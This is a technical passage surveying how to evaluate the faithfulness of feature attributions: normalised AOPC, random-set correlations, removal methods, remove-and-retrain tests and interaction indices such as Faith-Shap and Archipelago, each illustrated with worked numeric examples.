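Finding the limits takes the most computation. The exact version tries all N! orders, which is about 479 million for 12 features. Many of these orders pass through the same sets, so an implementation that stores its results needs only 4,096 runs of the model, but that number doubles with every extra feature. The faster version uses beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the B partial orders with the highest totals after each step. A second search keeps the lowest totals to find the other limit. Together, the two searches need roughly B × N² runs, or 50,000 for 100 features and a beam of 5. That took about a minute for one input on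 a BERT model with 110 million parameters, and inputs of 512 tokens took about ten minutes.

A beam of 5 gave stable limits on four of the five text datasets, but news classification needed a beam of 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some features there have an effect only when several are removed together, though they didn't test this. The explanation is plausible because in an OR of three features, the first two removals change nothing, so a narrow search may discard that partial order before the third removal changes the output. If the search misses the true maximum, the normalised score comes out too high.

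The experiments covered twelve language models and eight attribution methods. On short restaurant and business reviews, the upper limit of AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising the scores often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. Across datasets, the rank correlation between the raw and normalised orderings of models ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 when features were removed from the top of the feature ranking, and from 0.43 to 1.0 when they were removed from the bottom. The orderings of attribution methods changed less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99.

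Part of that stability is guaranteed, because rescaling can't change which of two rankings has the higher AOPC on any one input to one model. The order of methods can change only through averaging over inputs. Rescaling can, however, change comparisons between models, and Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had made such comparisons with raw scores. They warn that this applies even to copies of one architecture trained from different random starting points.

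A perfect normalised score means only that no other removal order would lower the output faster on average. In the film review, the order that gets a perfect 1 puts "very" last, although the rule that produced the 0.9 couldn't have fired without it.

### Random sets and the effect of their size

The scores above test only sets that the ranking produces. Faithfulness correlation, from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020), instead uses random sets of a fixed size n. It is the correlation form of Sensitivity-n, which compares each set's summed attributions with the drop in the model's output when the set is removed.

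Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a stricter relative called infidelity. It also compares summed attributions with actual drops, but it takes the average squared difference between them, so low values are better. Doubling every attribution, which leaves a correlation unchanged, usually makes infidelity worse. (The general formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change to that feature. When features are simply present or absent, this reduces to a sum over the removed ones.)

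With three words, it is possible to compute both scores exactly, using every set of the chosen size.

| Score on the second review | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, one word removed | 1.00 | −0.36 |
| Correlation, two words removed | −0.61 | 0.96 |
| Infidelity, one word removed | 0 | 0.063 |
| Infidelity, two words removed | 0.180 | 0.053 |

Removing two words together instead of one reverses the ranking of the two explainers on both scores. The correlation also changes sign for each explainer. These numbers have no sampling noise, and the model and both attributions stay the same throughout.

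The size of the removed set, n, determines what the correlation measures. When n is 1, it compares each attribution with the loss from removing that feature alone. When n is d − 1, only one feature remains after each removal, so the correlation compares each attribution with the score that its feature achieves alone. In this review, removing "nice" causes no loss, but "nice" alone scores 0.7. Removing "very" causes a loss of 0.2, but "very" alone scores 0. Leave-one-out attributions therefore match the losses but can't match the scores of the features alone. Intermediate sizes mix the two comparisons, and at n = d there is only one possible set, so no correlation can be computed.

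Bhatt and colleagues proposed a simpler pattern, in which faithfulness rises with the size of the set until the set is large enough to contain all the informative features. But their results are mixed. They compared sets of 10 and 20 features on a hospital dataset for predicting sepsis, with zero as the stand-in value. Of six attribution methods, three had a higher correlation at 20 features than at 10, and three had a lower one. DeepLift, a method that traces differences from a baseline back through the network, fell from 0.84 to 0.43, while Integrated Gradients rose from 0.66 to 0.68 and became the highest-scoring method. The paper also describes the dataset as having 17 features, so it isn't clear what a set of 20 means. These results don't support a general rule about size, but they show that the choice of set size can change which method scores highest.

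Sampling adds further error. With 100 features, there are about 10^29 sets of size 50, so an evaluator can test only a tiny fraction of them. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be inaccurate for this reason. A random sample is also unlikely to include a particular small set that matters. With 100 features, a randomly drawn pair has only a 1 in 4,950 chance of being a given pair.

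### Explanations that name different amounts of text

Some explanations rank single words, while others rank pairs of words or pairs of longer phrases, so "the top three items" can mean three words or thirty. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared these three types by removing the same number of tokens (words or parts of words) for every type. For each input, they counted the distinct tokens in the top k phrase pairs, then went down the other two rankings until they had collected the same number.

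They compared two models and three underlying attribution methods on two tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and checking claims against evidence, which made twelve comparisons. Their scores also differ from those of DeYoung and colleagues. They count how often the predicted label changes or stays the same, not how far the probability moves, so higher sufficiency is better in their version.

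Single-token explanations had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the twelve comparisons and token pairs in the other five. Phrase pairs never led on comprehensiveness, but they led on sufficiency in seven comparisons, while single tokens led in three. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to context. A phrase includes words that don't affect the prediction, and these use up part of the removal budget. When only the named tokens remain, the same words help make the fragment meaningful. A few intact phrases may also be less unusual as input to the model than scattered words.

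Equal token counts make the comparison fairer, but they also favour explanations in which every token is decisive. A phrase that a reader needs to understand a negation counts as several removals, while "not" alone counts as one. Sun and colleagues also included random selections of the same average size as a check. On claim checking, token-pair and phrase-pair explanations often failed to beat random tokens on sufficiency, while single-token explanations consistently beat them.

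### Comparison with random sets

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the random comparison as the score. The method keeps only the top 20% of tokens from an attribution and computes the share of the model's score that remains, relative to the score on an empty input. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and 0.50 on an empty input, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal.

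The evaluator then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. If the named words preserve the prediction better than 46 of the random sets do, the win rate is 92%. A random choice would have a win rate of about 50%. This baseline helps because the sufficiency gap alone can be good for every explanation of a text, as happens when any fifth of the words is enough to reveal the answer.

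The main tests covered 56 settings, one for each combination of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English datasets and two attribution methods. Each dataset had 500 examples. When the procedure deleted all the other tokens, win rates ranged from 29.5% to 97.2% and were below 50% in 18 settings. Fourteen of those settings used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token, and four used attention.

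Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 explanations "anti-faithful", meaning worse than random, but that is too strong for most of them. It is safer to conclude that many did no better than chance at finding tokens that preserve the prediction. Only two had win rates below 40%, and several were between 47% and 50%. The win rate also counts a tie with a random set as a loss, which pulls the rate down. On the second film review, keeping "good" and "nice" preserves a score of 0.7, the same as keeping "nice" and "very", so it doesn't count as a win against that pair. The result also depends on whether the procedure deletes the other tokens or replaces them with text from other examples, which changed one win rate from 86.4% to 42.6%.

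The same paper applied significance tests to an older model, BERT, with 100 random sets per example. In 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and attribution method, no example showed a significant advantage for the explanation. The test procedure may partly explain this result. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the paper applied its standard correction for testing many examples here, no example could pass unless at least about 10% of them passed together. In the other three combinations, 11.4%, 33.2% and 57.4% of examples passed, which is consistent with this.

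Comparing against random sets of the same size doesn't remove the effect of set size. Using GPT-2 on German text, Basu and Chakraborty varied the share of tokens kept. At 10%, gradients had a win rate of 54.5% against random sets of matching size, and attention had 47.2%. At 50%, attention had 66.6% and gradients had 42.0%. Because the random sets matched in size, the reversal can't come from larger sets being easier in general.

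The controls also don't test removal, because the win rate measures only what the named tokens preserve when they are kept. Of the three pairs in the film review, "very" and "good" scores better than the other two when kept but worse than both when removed.

### Different claims or worse measurements

Shanklin and colleagues describe all these disagreements by breaking a faithfulness score into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments into a single number. They reconstruct eight published scores in this form, including six that appeared above, and each reconstruction ranks explanations exactly as the original score does.

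| Score | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the named set | size of the drop | only one comparison |
| Sufficiency gap | the input with only the named set | smallness of the drop | only one comparison |
| AOPC | inputs without the top 1, 2, 3 … features | size of the drop | average |
| Insertion | inputs with only the top 1, 2, 3 … features | height of the score | average |
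| Faithfulness correlation | inputs without random sets of size n | drop paired with summed attributions | correlation |
| Infidelity | inputs altered according to a chosen distribution | squared error of the predicted drop | average |

Faithfulness scores can conflict badly, as in a constructed example where a model has four features and a full score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the model's score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three attributions are compared, and the two set-based faithfulness scores use each attribution's top two features.

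| Attribution | Infidelity on single removals (low is good) | Sufficiency gap (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one score. The first gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone but ranks last on both set-based scores. This happens even though removing more features never raises the model's output.

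Shanklin and colleagues argue that such scores specify different claims. A list of features might mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to support it. An attribution might be a forecast of score changes, a ranking, or a way to pick out a few features. Faithfulness requires the claim to be accurate but doesn't determine which claim the explanation makes, so someone has to decide that from the explanation's purpose. (Their main case is the notice that a lender must send after refusing credit.)

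The rival view is that the scores are all meant to measure the same thing and some fail to. Shanklin and colleagues mention a 2025 comparison in which Miró-Nicolau and co-authors concluded that some scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". If unreliability were the only reason the scores disagree, the disagreements should shrink as evaluators take larger samples and measure more carefully.

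In the film review example, the model's rules and its outputs for all eight combinations of the three words are known, but the sufficiency gap and comprehensiveness still rank "very, good" and "good, nice" in opposite orders. More data wouldn't reconcile the rankings, because each pair is the correct answer to a different question. "Very, good" ranks first on the sufficiency gap because those two words were enough for the 0.9, while "good, nice" ranks first on comprehensiveness because removing both words drops the output to zero.

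Changing one of the three choices can remove the conflict. Suppose the model calls a review positive when the score is above 0.5, and the evaluator counts only changes of label, as Sun and colleagues do. Keeping either pair alone now preserves the label, and of the two pairs, only "good" and "nice" changes the label when removed. The comparisons are the same as before, but the conflict is gone because scores of 0.9 and 0.7 now count the same. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user cares about the score or the label.

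The measurement view fits other cases better. Correlations from 50 random sets and from 5,000 estimate the same quantity, and the smaller sample gives the worse estimate. A tie-break unrelated to any claim about the model moved the insertion average of leave-one-out from 0.60 to 0.80. A beam search for the upper limit of AOPC is wrong by definition when it misses that limit. Shanklin and colleagues allow for such errors, and they leave open whether the choice of stand-in value is one of them or a difference in claims.

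Their account misses a problem with comparisons between models. It treats two scores as equivalent if one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, even if the scale and shift depend on the model and the input. Under this definition, raw and normalised AOPC are one specification. This is right for choosing between two explanations of one prediction, but it leaves out the error that Edin and colleagues found, in which raw scores made the worst ranking for one model look better than the best ranking for another.

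The argument against deeper disagreement is also weaker than it looks, because Shanklin and colleagues' framework allows only scores that measure an explanation using the model's outputs. They conclude from this common feature that the eight scores share a standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation would reject that standard, and would call "good, nice" an unfaithful explanation of the review's 0.9 regardless of its comprehensiveness. The scores in the table can't settle this dispute because they all rely on the standard in question.

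When two scores based on outputs disagree, exact calculation on a small model shows why. If they still conflict after the evaluator has tested every relevant set, they measure different things, and the evaluator has to choose which to measure. If the conflict disappears, it came from the sampling, the search or the tie-breaking. Testing every set is infeasible on large inputs, but repeating the evaluation with more random sets, a wider beam and several tie-breaks will expose many of the errors that have nothing to do with the explanation.

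## What removing many features does to the input

Removing many features can produce an input unlike those the model was trained on, which researchers call off-distribution. Larger samples and wider searches don't fix this. A film review missing one word still reads like a review, but one missing 80% of its words is a string of fragments, and a model trained on whole reviews never had to learn a sensible score for it. If the score falls, the model may have lost its evidence or the input may have stopped making sense, and D(S) doesn't distinguish between the two.

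Basu and Chakraborty provide some evidence of how much damage removal can do. They removed steps from the written reasoning of ten language models on six tasks, and compared raw comprehensiveness with the win rate against random removals of the same size. The two measures led to different conclusions in 53 settings. In 49 of those, comprehensiveness looked good but the named steps didn't clearly beat random ones. With Llama-70B on commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was only 19%, so removing almost any steps would have ruined the answer.

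### What each removal method does to a correlated pair

The damage to the input depends on how the evaluator removes features. In text, the evaluator can delete a word and close the gap, replace it with a mask token, or set the numbers that represent it inside the model to zero. For images and tables, evaluators often substitute a fixed value such as the average. They can also sample a replacement from the data, given the features that remain.

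There is still no standard way to remove features. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top-ranked words with whitespace, while *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs regions of images and replaces words with padding tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations use a placeholder because it keeps the length of the text stable.

The methods differ most when two features nearly always occur together, like the last two words of "We flew to San Francisco".

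| Method | Remove "San" | Remove both words |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "We flew to Francisco" | "We flew to" |
| Mask token or zero vector | "We flew to ___ Francisco" | "We flew to ___ ___" |
| Sampling given the rest | almost always "San" again | another destination, such as "New York" |

Deletion and placeholders produce odd text in both columns. Sampling keeps the text natural, but when only "San" is removed, it puts "San" back, so the drop is close to zero even if the model relies heavily on that word. Sampling changes the city only when the words are removed together.

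Suppose a lender has two measures of income, each expressed in standard deviations from the average. They follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.9. An applicant is 2 standard deviations above average on both, and three models each give this applicant a score of 4.

| Model | Stand-in | D(first) | D(second) | D(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × first | average | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 × first | sampled given the rest | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
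| first + second | average | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| first + second | sampled given the rest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| first + second + (first − second)² | average | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| first + second + (first − second)² | sampled given the rest | −0.03 | −0.03 | 3.8 |

Removing one measure by replacing it with its average creates an applicant with 0 on that measure and 2 on the other. Among real applicants with 2 on one measure, the other is usually between about 1.4 and 2.2, so a 0 is extremely rare. Removing both creates an applicant who is average on both, so here the single removals are the unrealistic ones. Removing more features therefore doesn't always make an input less realistic. Unrealistic inputs can change the measured drops. The third model's squared term averages only 0.2 on real applicants, but it changes the drop from each single removal from 2 to −2.

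Sampling mostly avoids that problem but creates another. The second model only adds the two measures, but its drops under sampling give a pairwise interaction of 0.2 + 0.2 − 4 = −3.6, which looks like strong redundancy in the model but comes from the data. The first model never reads the second measure, but its Shapley values under sampling are 2.2 and 1.8, so the unused measure gets nearly half the credit. Lu (2025) reports this as a standing objection to sampling given the rest in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*.

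There is also a good argument for sampling the removed features given the remaining ones. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that if two models agree on every realistic input, this method gives them the same scores after any removal. Using fixed replacement values, or sampling without regard to the remaining features, doesn't guarantee this. Earlier researchers exploited the lack of a guarantee by altering models so that LIME and SHAP no longer revealed the models' use of a sensitive feature.

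The guarantee assumes that the evaluator can sample from the true distribution, which is hard to estimate. The results can also be less stable than with a fixed stand-in. Lin and colleagues show that if L limits how fast the model's output changes with its input, it also limits how fast the scores change after removal with a fixed stand-in. When replacements are sampled based on the remaining features, the limit rises to L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible score and M measures how quickly the distribution of replacements shifts as the remaining features change. For two normally distributed features, their formula gives an M of about 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 5 at 0.99. These are worst-case limits, so real scores may be much steadier.

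In text, a natural replacement can itself affect the model's prediction. In one of Lu's examples, a model correctly labels the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. After "confusing" is replaced with "brief", the probability of a negative label is 0.03. Also replacing "plot" with "practice" raises it to 0.51. Most of that increase probably comes from adding "practice" rather than removing "plot", because "practice is fun but brief" is a strange thing to write about a film.

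A fixed stand-in is better for finding which features the model's formula uses, provided the altered inputs aren't too strange, while sampling is better for measuring how much information disappears with a feature. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that the two approaches can give different attributions for the same model and input.

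### Exposing the model to removed features

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal argued that when someone replaces features and a trained model's output changes, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. They therefore thought the usual complaint about off-distribution inputs, that nobody can tell whether lost information or the strange input caused the drop, was not quite right. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

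One objection is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. But on unfamiliar inputs, the model's output also depends on its random starting point and on settings its designers chose for other reasons. Suppose a model is trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Removing the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in training. For every word, the drop in the model's score then depends on its score for the mask token, which it could not have learned from the data.

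One remedy is to train the model on inputs that have had many features removed. For every example in a training batch, the method adds a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets.

To measure the benefit of the extra training, Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recorded how far accuracy fell. With ordinary training, accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or stopped the model from attending to the removed tokens. For BERT on film reviews, using zero vectors gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower than using mask tokens. After the extra training, accuracy on altered inputs was up to 22.9 points higher, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

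Averaging over replacements from a language model did surprisingly badly, often scoring more than 10 points below the best method. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of how familiar the altered inputs are, but that is doubtful here. A fluent replacement can lower accuracy without being unfamiliar if it contains evidence for another label, as "practice" did.

The extra training also lowered comprehensiveness on every dataset in the main comparison by Hase and colleagues when a random search chose the explanations. The largest fall was from 55.8 to 31.6 points, on yes-or-no questions about a passage. They conclude that the ordinary models' higher scores came partly from inputs those models couldn't handle, where it is easy to push confidence towards 0 or 1.

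That is probably part of the answer, but the fall of 24 points doesn't measure damage alone. Training a model to predict the label from a twentieth of the words encourages it to learn backup evidence. The model may then hold up better because it has become more redundant internally, in which case its lower comprehensiveness correctly reflects that change.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the remedy a requirement by defining an attribution as faithful only if the model's training covered the altered inputs used to define that attribution. The paper says that perturbation methods violate this condition because their baselines are off-distribution. That claim is too broad, since a model trained the way Hase and colleagues propose could meet the condition.

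### Remove and retrain

Another approach leaves the original model alone and trains new ones for the test. Hooker and co-authors introduced it in 2019 as remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for every input in the training and test sets.
2. In each input, replace the top k features with a fixed value.
3. Train a new model on the altered training set, with the original labels.
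4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat with larger values of k.

A steep fall in the new model's accuracy is evidence in the explainer's favour. The model was trained on many altered inputs, so their unfamiliarity can't explain the fall.

Retraining can make a correct explanation look wrong, because the new model can learn to use whatever information remains. In the example with two income measures, suppose the label is whether the first is above average. The original model uses only the first measure, and the explanation correctly names it. Replacing that measure with its average lowers the original model's accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. A retrained model can switch to the second measure and be right 86% of the time. If the second were an exact copy of the first, accuracy would stay at 100%, and the explanation would seem to have named a feature that doesn't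 matter. ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the data, and the original model may never have used that information.

The location of the removed pixels can also reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a model classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a blank patch in its place. The retrained model can infer the label from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

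To test how well the positions of removed pixels alone predict an image's class, Rong and colleagues trained a network only on masks that record those positions. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

They separate the sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, and let I(A; B) be the information that A and B share. Then

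I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained model can reach. On the right, the first term is what the altered image adds for someone who already has the mask, which is the part the evaluator wants to measure. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the altered image. If the removed pixels are all one recognisable grey, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the result includes everything the mask reveals.

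Rong and colleagues make removed pixels hard to spot by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If several adjacent pixels are missing, the method solves for all of them together. It restores an isolated pixel almost unchanged, but turns a large removed patch into a smooth blur. The method takes little compute and approximates sampling the removed pixels conditional on the remaining ones. It treats correlated features in much the same way as that sampling does.

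The table gives rank correlations between orderings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10.

| Orderings compared | Fixed value | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
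| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The Remove and Debias (ROAD) test omits retraining because retraining changed the ranking of explainers very little once the removed features had better replacements. ROAD took about 33 seconds per explainer, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

Tests can agree and still be wrong, and ROAD's results still depend on the shape of the mask. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred attribution maps or spread out their peaks, which can't add information about the model. Both changes lowered accuracy under ROAD in most comparisons, so the explanations appeared to improve. This may be because solid patches are harder to fill in than scattered pixels. Neighbour averaging has no obvious equivalent for words, and *Noiser* (2025) warns that substituting even one token can take a text off-distribution.

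### The sign problem

ROAR often finds that respected explainers do no better than removing features at random. In 2026, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, traced much of this to negative attributions. ROAR removes features from the highest attribution down, so it removes the most negative ones last, even though they can contain a lot of information about the label.

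This can happen because classifiers convert raw scores into probabilities that must add up to 1. For example, a photo with the fur hidden might have raw scores of 3 for cat, 0 for dog and 0 for car, which gives cat a probability of 0.91. Showing the fur adds 1 to cat and 2 to dog, which lowers cat's probability to 0.87. The fur therefore gets a negative attribution for cat, even though it raised cat's raw score. ROAR leaves the fur in the image, and the retrained model can use it to rule out cars.

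One correction is to rank features by the absolute value of their attributions. This removes the fur early, but it still leaves redundant features that the original model didn't use. Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test by keeping the top-ranked features, removing the rest, retraining, and counting high accuracy as good. An explanation then needs to preserve useful evidence but doesn't have to find every copy of it.

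One experiment compared three gradient-based explainers on three image datasets with 90% of the features removed. Under ROAR, all three explainers did worse than random removal, and their ranking changed from dataset to dataset. When the retrained models received only the top-ranked 10% of features, Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three datasets.

Cai and colleagues count this as a success because theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to perform best, but this is weak support for the new test. The evaluation filled in the removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may favour it. The mask can also still reveal the label when the top-ranked features are kept, but the leaked information now raises the explainer's score instead of lowering it. The explanation of why ROAR goes wrong is more convincing than the evidence that its replacement ranks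 explainers correctly.

### Whether retraining tests the right model

The main objection to all of these schemes is that retraining evaluates a different model from the one the explanation describes. If a bank refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know about the model the bank used. A second model that can reach the same accuracy from other features has little to do with that decision. ROAR also gives one result for a whole dataset of explanations, so it can't show whether a particular applicant's explanation was faithful.

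Hase and colleagues avoid the mismatch by training the model on inputs with features removed, then explaining and using that same model. This works for individual predictions, but it doesn't help with a model that is already in use.

As a compromise, Cai and colleagues freeze the network's hidden layers, which turn the input into internal features, and retrain only the last layer, which turns those features into a class. The last layer can adjust to altered images, but the frozen layers can't learn to extract evidence they didn't extract before. This answers much of the objection, although the new last layer can still use internal features that the old one didn't. The method uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, so it is about a hundred times faster than full retraining.

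Basu and Chakraborty argue that only the unmodified model is relevant to an audit. They keep the model fixed and compare two removal methods: deleting features, and replacing them with words from other examples (after filtering out words that indicate a label). For attention-based explanations, the choice of method changed whether five of 28 model-dataset combinations reached the 55% win rate that Basu and Chakraborty count as positive evidence.

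On short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in 67% of cases, with a median gap of only 1.7 points. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher rate, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review does more damage. For Llama 3.2, the rate on these reviews was 71.3% under deletion and 91.8% under replacement. The choice of method can also change which explainer scores higher. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention for Llama 3.2 beat gradients by about 3 points under deletion but lost by about 41 under replacement. Qwen's attention scores on that task were nearly the same under both methods (77.3% and 77.5%), so the result for Qwen is much easier to trust.

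### What to report

A reader can't interpret a removal score without knowing the removal method in enough detail to repeat it. "Masked" could mean that the features were replaced with a mask token, a padding token or a space. If the evaluator sampled replacements, they should report where the replacements came from and which remaining features the sampling took into account.

An evaluation should also give the number or share of features removed at each step. *Tracing the Evidence* removes tokens in up to 20 roughly equal groups, so on a long input even the first step removes about 5% of the tokens. An average over the whole curve doesn't show whether the score fell at 5%, where the input may still be readable, or at 80%, where it probably isn't.

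Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two removal methods, with random removals of the same size for comparison, and treating any disagreement between the methods as uncertainty about the explanation. The second method should damage the input in a different way from the first. In their tests of GPT-2 on film reviews, attention's win rate was 59.8% under deletion, 12.9% with a token for unknown words and 13.4% with a padding token. The two placeholders give similar results only because both produce inputs that GPT-2 can't handle.

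## Explanations that score groups and interactions

Describing the three drops of an interacting pair takes three scores. The features get scores a and b, and the pair gets a score c that counts only while both features are present. The predicted drop is then a + c for removing the first feature, b + c for removing the second, and a + b + c for removing both. To match the real drops, c must equal the pairwise interaction I. The scores (a, b, c) are (0, 0, 1) for AND and (1, 1, −1) for OR, and in both cases they predict every removal exactly.

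The same idea works for more features, but an exact description needs a score for every set, or 1,023 scores for ten features. Methods that score sets therefore keep only some of these scores, and they differ mostly in which ones.

### Interaction indices

An interaction index scores every set up to a chosen size. With a maximum size of two, 20 features get 20 single scores and 190 pair scores. The Shapley interaction index extends Shapley values in this way. For a pair, it is

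Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) ],

where v(S) is again the score when the model receives only the features in S, and the sum runs over every set T that contains neither i nor j. The right-hand bracket is the interaction of i and j when the features in T are the only others present. If T contains all the other features, the bracket equals I. The index averages over all these contexts and gives each size of T the same total weight.

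For a two-feature AND, the only context is the empty one, so the pair gets a score of 1. The single features each have a Shapley value of ½. The three scores add up to 2, although removing both features lowers the output by only 1. The Shapley values already include the interaction, so adding the pair score counts it twice.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Faith-Shap*, object to this double counting. Their alternative builds on the fact that ordinary Shapley values solve a regression problem. If the subsets have certain weights, no other set of single-feature scores predicts v(S) better. Faith-Shap keeps the weights and adds terms for larger sets. It chooses the scores E to minimise

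Σ μ(S) × [ v(S) − Σ E(T) ]².

The outer sum runs over every subset S of the features, and the inner sum over every T inside S with at most ℓ members. The weight μ(S) is (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)], which is largest when S is nearly empty or nearly full. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the fit must be exact there. Setting ℓ to 1 gives the Shapley values.

Here are the scores for the two-feature AND, and the drops predicted by adding up every score that a removal affects. The true drop is 1 in both cases.

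| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Pair | Predicted drop, 1 removed | Predicted drop, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | none | ½ | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
| Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two features, Faith-Shap has enough scores to fit every subset, but with three features and ℓ = 2 it does not. For an AND of three features, it gives each feature −1/6 and each pair ½. The predicted drop is 5/6 for removing one feature and 7/6 for removing two, but the true drop is 1 in both cases. Over all seven possible removals, the absolute errors add up to 1, compared with 3 for the Shapley values and 2 for the best possible single-feature scores. Pair scores therefore reduce the error a lot here, even though the real interaction involves three features. But the −1/6 is an artefact of the fit, since no feature in an AND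 ever lowers the output.

The two indices can also disagree about whether a pair interacts at all. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, 11 workers share a task that needs at least two of them. Each worker adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because the two may not cooperate. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0 because it averages an interaction of +1.9 when nobody else is working, −1.1 when one other worker is, and −0.1 in all larger groups. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 that define the payoff. It predicts the payoff well for nearly every group size, but for one worker alone it predicts 0.95 when the payoff is 0.

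### Archipelago

Both indices score what a pair does beyond the effects of its members. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu think this misleads readers (*How does this interaction affect me?*, 2020). For example, "bad" and "awful" in a review are redundant, so together they lower the sentiment by less than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is therefore positive, and an index based on it can give two negative words a positive score.

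Their method, Archipelago, measures the effect of the whole set S instead:

φ(S) = v(S) − v(∅).

It inserts the set into the baseline input and records how much the score changes, so "bad" and "awful" get a negative value. This takes two runs of the model per set. But φ(S) equals the joint drop D(S) only if S doesn't interact with the rest of the input. In Camburu and colleagues' "very good" review, inserting "very" and "good" raises the score by 0.9, but removing them lowers it by only 0.2.

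Archipelago is designed to avoid this problem by first finding groups that don't interact with each other. It measures each pair's interaction once with all the other features present and once with all of them absent, averages the squares, and merges interacting pairs that share a feature. For 100 features this takes about 10,000 runs. In the film review, "good" interacts with both "very" and "nice", so the three words become one group with a score of 0.9. That score is correct for removing all three words, but it doesn't show the effect of removing only one or two.

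Checking pairs with everything else absent detects the interaction in the three-way OR, where removing any two features from the complete input changes nothing, but it misses interactions in other functions. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least three of five features are present. No pair interacts when the other three features are all present or all absent, so Archipelago would treat the five as separate and give each a score of 0, even though removing any three changes the output. Tsang and colleagues assume that interactions needing a mixture of present and absent features are unlikely. They compared their scores with those of other methods using people's annotations of text and images, which is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

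### Sum-of-Parts

You et al., who derived the lower bounds on error for single-feature scores, also prove that m groups are enough to explain a polynomial with m terms with zero insertion and deletion error. Each term gets one group, whose score is the term's value.

For the function x1x2 + x2x3 with all three features equal to 1, the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} each score 1. A group's score is added once all its members are present and lost as soon as any member is removed. The scores therefore correctly predict that removing x1 lowers the output by 1, that removing x2 lowers it by 2 because x2 belongs to both groups, and that removing x1 and x3 together also lowers it by 2.

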